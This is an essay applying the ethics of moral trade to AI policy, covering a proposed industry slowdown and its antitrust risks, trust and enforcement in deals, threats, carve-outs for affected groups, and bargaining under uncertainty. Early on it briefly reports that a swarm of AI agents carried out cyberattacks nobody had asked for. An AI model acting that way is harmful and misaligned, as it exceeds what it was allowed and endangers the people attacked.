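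AI companies could also seek restraint from one another. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief in the industry that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk going first. An agreement is the usual remedy for this free-rider problem, which would also leave a shared inspectorate unfunded.

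On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a deal in three steps. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

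Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control safety.

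US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that any of the four companies may slow down by itself. They object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint". If each company promised to release improvements more slowly as long as its rivals did the same, a court could see that as a promise to limit output.

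A safety motive may not protect an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, so the engineers could not defend their agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

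The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. It is not obvious that executives promised each other anything by publicly praising the same essay on the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But that statement asked the government to act, and the law generally protects competitors who petition the government together.

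Vaguer promises are safer for the companies in court, but they give rivals little reason to slow down. A specific schedule with inspections would be a much better trade, though it would also give the plaintiffs much better evidence.

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, which officials would not need to join. Altman replied for OpenAI that companies do not need to wait for an exemption before starting. He is probably right about outside evaluators, which each company can admit on its own, but limits on the rate of progress are harder to arrange without an agreement. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

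A waiver calls for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader most. A sincere proposal and a self-interested one could be worded identically, as with labour clauses in trade agreements.

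A law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule do not need to agree with one another. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace frontier development. But President Trump had dismissed September's calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy", and he could veto such a bill. Meanwhile, each company can make its own promises. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but neither it nor any rival that follows is bound to continue if the other stops.

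## Broken promises, threats and harm to outsiders

A company that slows down because its rival promised to do the same trusts that the rival really is slowing down and would not have slowed down anyway. Ord calls these factual trust and counterfactual trust, and considers the lack of them the main practical obstacle to moral trade.

Someone buying fruit needs little trust of either kind, because the customer can see the apples and knows the greengrocer wouldn't have given them away for free. But Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and even Paul may not know whether he would have given up meat in a few years without her.

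### Making a promise worth keeping

One remedy for weak factual trust is repetition. Suppose Victoria and Paul check on each other once a year, always discover cheating, and end the deal when they do. In the invented scores given earlier, Paul gets 2 points for a year in which both keep the deal, and 3 points for a year in which Victoria pays and he goes on eating meat. If the deal always has a chance δ of lasting another year, keeping his promise is worth

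2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

Cheating gets Paul 3 points once, so he does better to keep his promise if δ is above one third. For Victoria, who gets 4 points a year from the deal and could get 5 by cheating, δ only has to be above one fifth. For the strong partisan in Pelc's model, who would get 100 points from a kept deal and 550 from cheating, δ has to be above about 82 percent.

Repeating a trade discourages cheating most when neither camp knows when the deal will end. If both knew which year would be the last, neither would have anything to lose by cheating that year. Expecting this, they would have no future cooperation to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning could lead them to cheat from the first year.

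A deposit can deter cheating even if the parties trade only once. Each gives money to a third party and forfeits it if caught breaking the deal. If cheating is worth $200 to Paul and Victoria has a 10 percent chance of catching him, a deposit of more than $2,000 makes his expected loss larger than his gain. Ord compares this to an actor's contract. A court won't force an actor to make a film, but it will make him pay for backing out.

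It also helps to make people's choices public, as Center on Long-Term Risk suggests, so that those who cooperate earn a reputation that benefits them later. This depends on complete records, but according to Bot Mutiny, a watchdog alleges that Leading the Future's payments through its Delaware companies broke disclosure rules. Even an accurate record may not show whether a donation helped fund campaigns. Sledge notes that Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Such a gift can still free other money for campaigns.

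Trust also depends on the other side's moral views. Ord points out that most forms of consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, imply that people should break a promise if they would face no penalty and no damage to their reputation. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself is a safer partner. The safety camp's values are mainly utilitarian, so accelerationists could reasonably ask it for stronger guarantees. A utilitarian can reply that advocates who deal with the same congressional offices every month always have a reputation to lose.

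### What a contract cannot settle

If Paul doesn't do what a contract requires, Victoria can take evidence of that to court. But contract law doesn't help with counterfactual trust, because neither of them can produce evidence of what Paul would have done without the contract.

Doubt of this kind makes a deal less valuable. Suppose Victoria thinks there is a chance *c* that Paul will give up meat anyway. The deal is worth 4 points to her, while refusing it is worth 5*c* points on average, since she might get what she wants for nothing. She should refuse if *c* is above 80 percent. Paul, who would get 3 points if Victoria gave the money unprompted, should refuse if he thinks the chance of that is above 67 percent.

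Factual trust benefits from a long relationship, but the longer a commitment lasts, the harder it is to say what either side would have done without it. Short, renewable terms like Victoria and Paul's let the relationship continue while allowing the parties to check at each renewal whether the other side still needs a reason to cooperate. The Great American AI Act would have set a three-year term, and it is hard to predict what an AI company would do unprompted that far ahead.

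Friends can usually believe each other's account of what they would have done without a trade. But they also want to help each other, so they are more likely to have helped anyway. The same is true of political camps. The safety camp can be fairly sure that accelerationists would not have accepted compulsory audits without a trade, but it can't be as sure about the ethics camp, which wants audits for its own reasons.

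### The vote-swapping websites

People who swapped votes in US presidential elections had to trust strangers in both ways. *Porter v. Bowen* (Fisher, 2007), an appeals court opinion on such swaps, describes a site that put Nader and Gore supporters in email contact in 2000 and left them to reach an agreement. The site matched 5,041 people in the four days before California's secretary of state threatened its owners with prosecution.

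Fisher lists three ways to cheat. People could lie about where they lived, use several email addresses to trade the same vote more than once, or lie about how they would vote. The court found no evidence that anyone had cheated, but because ballots are secret, no one could check how people actually voted.

Most of Ord's remedies were unavailable. The partners couldn't check each other's ballots and would probably never deal with each other again. Deposits would have been risky, since the court protected the swaps partly because no money changed hands. The site told its users that a swap was "just a friendly agreement" and advised them to choose someone they knew. The ruling protected people's right to make these agreements but gave them no way to enforce one. The court declined to rehear the case in 2008, over some judges' dissents, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Petition for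 Rehearing En Banc*.

Tens of thousands of people signed up to swap votes in 2016, most of them to stop Donald Trump from beating Hillary Clinton, according to Fortune (2016). Open cheating seems to have been rare. West (2017), in *Vote Pairing is a Cost-Effective Political Intervention*, reviewed a sample of 100 users' messages from a site where he had volunteered, and found one person who broke a promise to swap. Quiet cheating would not show up in the messages, but West thinks there was little to gain by it. A Trump supporter who tricked a Clinton voter in a safe state would change a vote that was very unlikely to affect the result, though the trick might also prevent a genuine swap. West suspects that fear of fraud put off many more people than the actual risk justified.

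*A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping* (Coppock 2018) showed that counterfactual trust was a bigger problem. Coppock worked with another site, Trump Traders, on an experiment with 4,500 supporters of minor candidates in swing states who had asked for a partner. He randomly chose 500 whom the site would not match, and to them it looked as if the site had failed to find anyone. Among those who answered his survey after the election, 25 percent of the unmatched group said they had voted for Clinton, compared with 57 percent of the group he had assigned to a match.

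So about a quarter of these voters would have voted for Clinton without a deal. In the matched group, about 44 percent of the Clinton votes (25 of every 57) would have happened anyway. The offer of a match changed about a third of the group's votes. Coppock had expected a smaller effect, since someone who disliked Trump enough to swap votes would probably have settled for Clinton. These figures are rough, because only 218 of the 4,500 people answered the survey and all of them reported their own votes. Only 37 percent of the matched group said they had completed a swap, so a completed swap probably had a larger effect than the offer of one.

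The trade could still be worthwhile for Clinton's supporters. West reports that Trump Traders matched two Clinton supporters with each minor-party voter. If 44 percent of the Clinton votes they received would have happened anyway, they gave up about 3.6 votes in safe states for each extra vote in a swing state. That was a good trade for them because their own votes had almost no chance of affecting who became president. A trade can be worthwhile despite considerable doubt if each side gives up something it values very little.

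Coppock had hundreds of voters he could leave unmatched, so he could measure what people would have done without a deal. Anyone bargaining with one government or a handful of AI companies has no comparison group. The best substitute is whatever plans the other side announced before the talks began.

### Who can promise on a camp's behalf

Each vote-swapper controlled one vote and could promise it, whereas nobody controls the safety camp or the accelerationists. The head of an advocacy group can promise its endorsement, lobbying and budget, but its members can still write to Congress and its donors can fund someone else.

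Suppose the leading groups on two sides each agree to withdraw $10 million of advertising. The first side's donors accept the deal, but some of the second side's donors dislike it and give $6 million to a new group that continues the campaign. The first side has then given up $10 million of advertising while its opponents' advertising has fallen by only $4 million, even though every leader who signed kept their word.

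Political parties have the same problem. After Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act with Republican partners, she had to answer criticism from Democrats and advocacy groups who thought it would not rein in AI companies (WBUR, *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation*, 2026). Within a week, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. Some Democrats wanted to compromise and others wanted sweeping regulation. A Republican who made a concession to Trahan could not count on other Democrats' votes in return.

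A group can lose allies just by negotiating if the deal falls through. Another reason to begin in private, according to Leicht, is that a public offer looks weak. He thought safety advocates might already take Dean Ball's proposal as a sign that accelerationists could not win preemption alone, and that accelerationists would see a public offer from the safety camp as a sign of desperation.

But secrecy makes promises harder to enforce. If a group privately promised to stand aside and then fought the deal, the other side would struggle to complain in public, because the group had never admitted making the promise. Passing the deal into law solves much of this problem, because a law binds even people who never agreed to it, but it is difficult to get enough people to stand by the deal until Congress votes.

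### Threats

Some bargains leave one side worse off even when everyone keeps their word. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice says she will mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she uses them for things he doesn't value. If he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob thinks the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In a moral trade, by contrast, he could refuse and be no worse off.

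Threats of attack advertising work in the same way. Leicht imagines the super PAC Leading the Future calling congressional offices, mentioning its $100 million and its willingness to spend it on "ugly primaries", and then listing groups it hopes they aren't talking to. A lawmaker must then either give up advice she may have wanted or risk facing the advertisements, so she would be better off if the super PAC did not exist. An offer to support her campaign isn't a threat if she can decline without being punished, though it may be objectionable for other reasons.

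Leicht's case for a preemption deal relies partly on this kind of pressure. He argued that a deal could satisfy the most reasonable demands of the super PAC Leading the Future and redirect the rest of its spending. If the safety camp signed mainly to make the super PAC leave it alone, it would be giving in to a threat, even if it also got some rules it wanted.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison does not by itself separate threats from ordinary opposition. A threat involves doing something mainly because the other side will make concessions to prevent it. The safety camp might well prefer a world in which accelerationists had never existed, but accelerationists would pursue preemption even if the safety camp had nothing to offer them, so they can fairly ask for something in return for dropping it.

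A proposed law can be a sincere demand or a threat. Suppose a safety group campaigns for a ban on new data centres. If it thinks the ban would make people safer, it can honestly offer to drop the campaign in exchange for audits. If it thinks the ban is useless and supports it only so that accelerationists will make concessions to stop it, it is behaving like Alice. If the ban would leave accelerationists 6 points worse off and is worth nothing to the group, they might make concessions worth 4 points to stop it. They would then be 4 points worse off than if nobody had proposed the ban. If they refuse and the ban passes, they lose 6 points and the group gains nothing. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the sincere campaign from the threat, because the group would make the same speeches in both cases.

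Lawmakers have some protection against threats. Leicht doubts that a rival election fund protects them much, because no fund can defend every lawmaker and many lawmakers don't want their elections to become a battleground, whoever wins. He thinks public opinion protects them more, since money rarely persuades politicians to defy voters on an issue voters care about. The November elections probably weakened the threat from Leading the Future too, because it did so badly in close races, but lawmakers who remember Alex Bores's defeat may still worry about being next.

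A group's threats eventually stop working if it never carries them out, but carrying them out is expensive. By Sledge's figures, the campaigns for and against Bores accounted for 42 percent of the $50.7 million that the two main AI networks spent on the 2026 primaries.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a small number of executed threats could cancel the gains from trade. Harm is often cheaper to cause than an equivalent good, and on many moral views it also counts for more. In Tomasik's example, a compromise gives each side 60 points instead of an expected 50 from a fight. Suppose a fraction *f* of all resources goes on carrying out threats, and each dollar spent this way does nine times as much harm as a dollar spent well does good. The compromise is then worth

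60(1 − *f*) − 9 × 60*f* = 60 − 600*f*.

The gain from compromise disappears when *f* reaches one sixtieth (about 1.7 percent), and the compromise is worth nothing when *f* reaches 10 percent.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion without extorting anything themselves. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. They also say they have not studied the subject closely and that little public research exists, partly because learning about threats can encourage people to make them.

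Their main concern is a distant future in which rival groups control enormous resources. A ratio of nine to one is probably too high for attack ads, which waste money and may remove a good legislator, but it could be far too low for a threat to release a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon.

### Doing harm in the hope of payment

People can also exploit moral trade without threatening anyone. Ord worries that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, an AI company that plans to train its next model in twelve months might hear that a government will reward developers for slowing down. It could announce a nine-month schedule and then accept the reward for going back to twelve. The company would keep its promise, but the government would have paid for the schedule the company had planned all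 along.

Ord compares this to insurance, which can make people more careless because someone else will pay for the damage. He accepts that such behaviour could use up much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that it would make things worse overall. If people strongly believed that offering to trade did more harm than good, they would stop offering.

This is less reassuring when many buyers act separately. Suppose ten foundations each pay companies to abandon dangerous projects. Each payment may do some good, but together the payments give companies a reason to start more such projects. A foundation that stopped paying would lose the benefit of its own deals without much changing the companies' incentives. All ten would have to stop together, so they would face a free-rider problem of their own.

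Buyers can protect themselves by paying only for improvements on what the seller was doing before anyone expected a payment. For example, a government could compare a company's schedule with its record over the previous two years. This would work less well as time passed, because a two-year-old record is weak evidence of how fast an AI company would be moving without the payment.

### A carve-out for the ethics camp

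Two parties can trade honestly, without threats, and still harm someone else. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House was negotiating with Congress in June 2026 to block state AI laws in return for laws on children's online safety, unauthorised digital copies of people and age checks. The deal would have given child-safety campaigners something they wanted, but free-speech groups objected. The White House had chosen a different trading partner from the one in the bargain discussed at The Curve, which changed which groups would bear the loss.

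*To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares preemption to the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, which many American workers blame for factory closures. Perriello found a deep divide between how ordinary people and the powerful think about AI. The comparison is apt in one respect, since a trade agreement can also benefit the countries that sign it while some of their citizens lose their jobs.

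In the invented bargain among three camps, the ethics camp loses 5 points because it depends on state laws. A carve-out would exempt state laws on consumer protection and discrimination from preemption. Suppose that accelerationists then gain 5 points from preemption instead of 8, the safety camp loses 2 instead of 4, and the ethics camp loses none instead of 6.

| | Safety camp | Accelerationists | Ethics camp |
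|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety rules | +10 | −3 | +1 |
| Preemption with the carve-out | −2 | +5 | 0 |
| Package with the carve-out | +8 | +2 | +1 |
| Package without the carve-out | +6 | +5 | −5 |

The package now benefits all three camps. The safety camp has its own reason to want the carve-out, which raises its score by 2 points but lowers the accelerationists' score by 3. Accelerationists will accept it only if they doubt that they can get the original package. If the alternative is no deal, they should accept the carve-out when they see less than a 40 percent chance of passing the package without it, because they gain 5 points from the original package and 2 points, or 40 percent as much, from the new one.

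They might doubt their chances because the ethics camp has enough friends in Congress to block the bill, or because the safety camp won't sign without the carve-out. If only the scores in the table mattered, the safety camp would struggle to insist on the carve-out, because it would still gain 6 points from the original package. Its refusal becomes believable if it would lose more than 6 points by betraying its allies. The safety groups that rejected the June draft spoke as if they cared a lot about such allies.

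Accelerationists also have to consider what they could win without conceding anything. Full preemption alone is worth 8 points to them, so they will refuse the package with the carve-out if they think they have more than a 25 percent chance of getting full preemption without a deal. For the original package, the threshold was 62.5 percent. A carve-out is therefore more likely to be accepted when accelerationists are politically weak, as they are after the November elections.

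The safety camp could make the carve-out easier to accept by giving up some of its own gain. Suppose it drops an audit requirement that gives it 2 points and takes 1.5 from accelerationists. The safety camp would then get 6 points, as in the original package, and accelerationists would get 3.5. Accelerationists should accept unless they think the original package has at least a 70 percent chance of passing. The ethics camp keeps its 1 point if it doesn't mind losing that audit.

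The wording of a carve-out matters as much as its presence, as the dispute over the Great American AI Act's preemption clause showed. Suppose there is a chance *r* that courts will read a carve-out so narrowly that it protects nothing. The ethics camp's expected score is then 1 − 6*r*, which is negative when *r* is above one sixth. The accelerationists' expected score is 2 + 3*r*, so they benefit from vague wording. The ethics camp should therefore ask for a list of the state laws that would survive.

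### Rotten compromises

Some harms to outsiders may be too serious for any gain to outweigh. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit generally defends political compromise, even when it sacrifices some justice for peace. He makes an exception for what he calls rotten compromises, agreements to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. He argues that people should refuse these no matter what they would gain. One of his main examples is the bargain between northern and southern states that allowed slavery to continue under the US Constitution.

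Ord is more optimistic and expects many trades to help outsiders. Victoria and Paul's deal, for instance, is good by the standards of anyone who cares about either animals or the poor. If there is a correct moral view that nobody holds, trades could also make the world worse by that view. Ord thinks this is unlikely, because people's moral views probably cluster around the truth.

People can also bargain for those who can't speak for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could persuade everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so required little of them. But the outsiders' protection then depends on whether their advocates have anything to offer. The people enslaved in 1787 could neither trade nor vote, and their supporters at the Constitutional Convention gave way.

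Margalit and Ord disagree most clearly about a trade that does great good overall but terrible harm to a few people. Ord's argument is about the balance of effects over many trades, so it can hold even if some trades are bad. Margalit would forbid a rotten compromise even if many good trades came with it.

By Margalit's standard, the package that leaves the ethics camp 5 points worse off is unfair but not rotten. Weaker protection against biased hiring software can do serious harm, but it doesn't amount to a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Trading chips for safety rules could come much closer to a rotten compromise. Suppose the United States supplied a government with advanced chips in return for safety audits, knowing that the government would use the chips to monitor and imprison a religious minority. The audits might reduce the risk of a catastrophe for everyone, but Margalit would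 still tell the United States to refuse. A safety advocate who thinks the audits could prevent human extinction may find that very hard to accept, since the minority would die in the catastrophe too.

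## Whether moral trade favours restraint

Margalit wants people to refuse some bargains however much they would gain. Most writing on moral trade pushes the other way. Tomasik, for example, thinks that groups with rival values fight more than they should and that nearly all of them would do better to settle. Applied to the camps in AI, the argument is roughly this:

1. No camp is sure to win.
2. Most camps could get most of what they value with less than full control.
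3. Fighting wastes resources or adds danger.
4. The camps can make deals that last.
5. Therefore each camp does better by compromising than by fighting to win outright.

*Why altruists should be cooperative* (Vinding, 2020) imagines two factions that each achieve 80 percent of their aims by cooperating, when a fight might have left both with far less. Neither has to respect the other's values to cooperate. Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonisation, but he would let others pursue it and hope for safeguards against future suffering in return.

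### Overconfidence and waiting

The November elections support the claim that no camp is sure to win, since both networks of AI super PACs lost races they had paid for. But people decide whether to settle by what they believe about their chances. On the curved frontier *x*² + *y*² = 100², a side that puts its own chance of winning at *p*₁ will refuse any deal worth less than 100*p*₁ to it, and its rival will refuse anything below 100*p*₂. A deal that satisfies both exists only if

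*p*₁² + *p*₂² ≤ 1.

Two sides that each estimate their chance of winning at 70 percent can still agree, because the squares of their estimates add up to 0.98, which is below the limit of 1. At 75 percent each, the total is 1.125 and no deal is possible. If one side is 95 percent sure of winning, the other must put its own chance at about 31 percent or less. Room for trade therefore makes up for some overconfidence. On a straight frontier, any two estimates that added up to more than 100 percent would rule out a deal unless fighting itself caused losses.

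Fearon describes a case of this kind. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 95 percent, the squares of the two probabilities add up to 1.15. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria, and Japan went to war.

In principle, a rival's refusal to back down is evidence that it is stronger than expected. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning for this reason. Tomasik is more hopeful about disagreements over facts, because he thinks very rational people would move towards each other's estimates. AI campaigners at least get regular corrections from polls and elections, and they can survive losing an election.

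A camp can agree with its opponent about today's odds and still hold out for better ones. Suppose a camp has an even chance of winning now, and an equal deal would give it about 71 points. In two years its chance will be either 80 percent or 20 percent, and Nash's bargaining solution would then give it about 91 points or 42. If it thinks these are equally likely, waiting is worth 66.5 points on average, so it should settle now. It should wait if it sees more than about a 59 percent chance of growing stronger.

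### How much control each camp needs

Some values make a sure share worse than a gamble. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to turn matter into one enormous happy brain, whose value rises with the square of its size. An even chance of getting all the available matter, *M*, is worth *M*²/2 on average, while a sure half is worth (*M*/2)², or only *M*²/4. The agent would give up the gamble only for at least about 71 percent of the matter, so no split would satisfy two such agents.

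Such agents may be rare, but policies with the same property are probably more common. If a halt on training the most capable models covered only half the world's developers, the others could carry on, and the danger might fall by much less than half. A safety advocate who believed this could reasonably prefer a 50% chance of a complete halt to a guaranteed partial one.

Trade also offers little when the value each side gets rises in proportion to its resources and the two sides have different ideals. In another of Tomasik's examples, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, and the first is twice as likely to win a fight. Dividing the resources two to one gives each exactly what it could expect from fighting, so compromise helps them only if the fight would destroy something. Forethought points out that even if two such parties found a single product that almost perfectly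 satisfied both, trade would only double what each got. A hundredfold gain would require a product close to ideal by a hundred different standards.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that values of this kind could become more common as people grow richer. Once people have met the needs that a little money can satisfy, they spend the rest on whatever they can always use more of. A bargain made now might therefore satisfy more people than one made after AI has greatly enriched everyone. Most demands in AI policy, such as audits or protection from biased software, currently have natural limits, so this part of the argument for compromise is fairly strong for now.

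### What a fight adds

Tomasik thinks opposed groups benefit society when they argue with evidence, even if their efforts cancel out in the short run, but he would rather they dropped their smear campaigns. The case for restraint is therefore stronger for attack advertising than for public debate.

The gain from blending two sides' values can be very small. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) describes two superpowers that are equally likely to win a race to build the first strong AI. The future will contain an amount of suffering *X* if one wins and 1.02*X* if the other does, so the race produces 1.01*X* on average. The essay supposes that a compromise would reduce this by about 0.1%, to 1.009*X*.

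That figure is deliberately low, and it leaves out the danger of the race. The essay separately argues that cooperation could slow an arms race and give people more time to think before making irreversible decisions. It also assumes a 35 percent chance that work meant to promote cooperation will hinder it, for example if activists upset a stable nuclear balance.

For AI, then, a race between developers or countries is a much better reason to compromise than a contest between super PACs. The super PACs waste some money, but developers who cut back on testing to stay ahead could put everyone at risk, including the winner.

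### Whether the winner would keep its word

The most dangerous fights may also be the hardest to settle, because one side expects to become so strong that the other couldn't hold it to a deal. Fearon's account of preventive war explains why. As an invented example, suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 point a year for ten years, and each would lose 1 point by going to war. The rising country has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now, but a 70 percent chance from next year.

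If the declining country fights now, it can expect 6 points (70 percent of 10, minus 1). If it waits, the rising country can give it at most the full point available in the first year. After that, the rising country need only give it what it could expect from a later war, which is 1.7 points (30 percent of 9, minus 1). Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.7 points. Both countries would prefer a ten-year deal that gave the declining one 6.5 points and the rising one 3.5, but the rising one can't bind itself to keep to it. The declining country attacks because it would later have to accept a worse peace, even if it never expects an invasion.

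*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive advantage, and nobody could then make it keep earlier treaties. Rivals might therefore attack before that happened, though they would struggle to judge from outside how close the country was. More openness would probably help, although a country that learned how far behind it was might become more willing to attack.

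The same essay suggests that reliable lie detection could show whether leaders meant to honour a treaty, and that developers could build an AI that refused to help its own country overpower others. Fearon describes an older remedy, in which European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. A country with a lead in AI could similarly share some of its computing power, though it would have to do so before the lead became decisive. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could eventually make contracts unbreakable, but that would come too late for a deal about who builds it first.

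Compromise is easier to sustain between camps inside the United States than between countries racing for superintelligence, even though compromise between countries would prevent more harm. The camp that loses a vote in Congress can still turn to the courts, state governments and the next election, so the winner has some reason to keep its promises.

### A longtermist who puts survival first

Some longtermists think that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs everything else. Suppose one of them values humanity's survival at 1,000,000 points and everything else at stake in AI policy at 100. Reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth 100 points to her, as much as everything else combined.

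She would be an unusually generous trading partner on most subjects. If the ethics camp could help reduce AI risk by even a hundredth of a point, she should be willing to support its rules on surveillance, its housing campaigns and its candidates. But no concession on other subjects could persuade her to accept a law that raised the risk by more than that. She could accept a measure that added some risk, such as preemption of state laws, only if the rest of the package removed more. Trade would moderate her methods and make her flexible about side issues, but it would not change her central demand.

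She also gains nothing from certainty on that central demand, because each percentage point of risk matters equally to her. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2 percent if the safety camp wins outright and 10 percent if it loses. With even odds of winning, the average is 6 percent, so she will refuse any deal that leaves the risk higher than that. If the fight itself adds 3 percentage points, she will accept anything below 9 percent. Accelerationists could then offer, for example, a 7 percent deal that lets them build faster than she would like.

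The longtermist's case for compromise therefore depends mainly on how much danger the fight adds. She has a strong reason not to race if she runs an AI company, but a much weaker reason to stop campaigning for strict laws. Tomasik's point that humanity's survival takes few resources to secure doesn't change this, because it applies to dividing up the universe once powerful AI exists and is under control. She disagrees with accelerationists about how to reach that point, and the speed they want may be exactly what she thinks is dangerous.

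Longtermists need not put survival this far ahead of everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think more is at stake in how good the future will be if humanity survives than in whether it survives. Their illustrative figures give humanity an 80 percent chance of surviving and assume that, if it does, it will achieve 10 percent of the best achievable value. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best achievable. Removing all extinction risk would raise this to 10 percent, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16 percent. A longtermist who accepts these figures has reason to bargain for a better future as well as for survival. She should also worry about a single camp imposing its values on the future, even her own camp if she might be mistaken.

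This view can also tempt people to seek power. If few futures are very good and others won't come to share one's values, taking control may look like the only way to reach a very good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that someone with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime, but by their illustrative figures would gain only about a millionth of the value that total control would bring. If people's values tend to converge under good conditions, the same person could do more by making survival or a good future slightly more likely.

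The reply works for most people but is weakest for those with the best chance of taking control. Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply their own power, and the head of a leading AI company might believe she can. They have other arguments against seeking power, but this calculation alone would not give her a reason to hold back.

### Restraint that doesn't depend on a bargain

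Restraint secured through trade usually lasts only while the other side has something to offer or withhold, like the truce that Rawls called a modus vivendi. Repeated dealings can restrain people even without a contract. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma in which the same players met many times. The successful strategies never cheated first, but they retaliated against cheating. They also weren't overly complicated or designed to outscore their partners. Tomasik concludes that people should offer cooperation first and withdraw it for a while if others don't return it.

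This too requires a rival that can retaliate. Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can't restrain them, because the victim won't survive to retaliate. Tomasik regards the final race for general AI as a single round of this kind, although the companies and countries in it have many earlier chances to cooperate or cheat.

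Moral uncertainty can restrain someone even if their opponents have no power. An accelerationist who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the safety camp's moral view is right has a reason for caution, and would still have it if every safety group closed.

Ord notes that choosing under moral uncertainty resembles moral trade, because both involve comparing options by how well they do on different moral views. However, he says that moral uncertainty has no equivalent of the default. If Victoria and Paul fail to agree, each goes on living as before. A single person torn between their views must still choose a diet and decide how to use her income. No separate outcome follows if her beliefs "fail to agree", so she can't require her choice to beat such an outcome on both views, and neither view gains an advantage from how well it would do without an agreement.

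Philosophers who want to model moral uncertainty as bargaining therefore have to supply a default. One option is an imaginary lottery in which each moral view's chance of deciding everything equals the person's confidence in it. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) examines another, in which each view receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to that confidence. Someone with 20 percent confidence in the safety camp's view would give that view a fifth of her money and time. In both options, confidence plays the role that power plays in political bargaining.

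The more common method multiplies an option's value on each view by one's confidence in that view and adds up the results. It may make people less moderate. The "total view" in population ethics holds that a future is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives improves it. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours what the total view recommends, even for someone who thinks that view is probably wrong.

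For example, suppose a policy would cause 10 deaths among present people and add 1,000 future lives. Someone has 2 percent confidence in the total view and 98 percent in a view that counts only present people. If a life counts equally on both views, the total view contributes an expected gain of 0.02 × 990, or 19.8 lives, and the other view an expected loss of 0.98 × 10, or 9.8 lives, so she should support the policy. If it added only 100 future lives, she should oppose it. Moral uncertainty may therefore do little to moderate a longtermist, and could make people who doubt longtermism act more like longtermists.

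Bargaining models seem less likely than a weighted sum to let an improbable view decide everything because its stakes are enormous. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply a version of Nash's solution and leave open whether it is better than the weighted sum, which their 2019 draft had tentatively preferred. MacAskill (2019) warns against drawing practical conclusions from moral uncertainty too quickly, partly because different moral issues interact. Moral uncertainty is a longer-lasting but less predictable source of restraint than trade.

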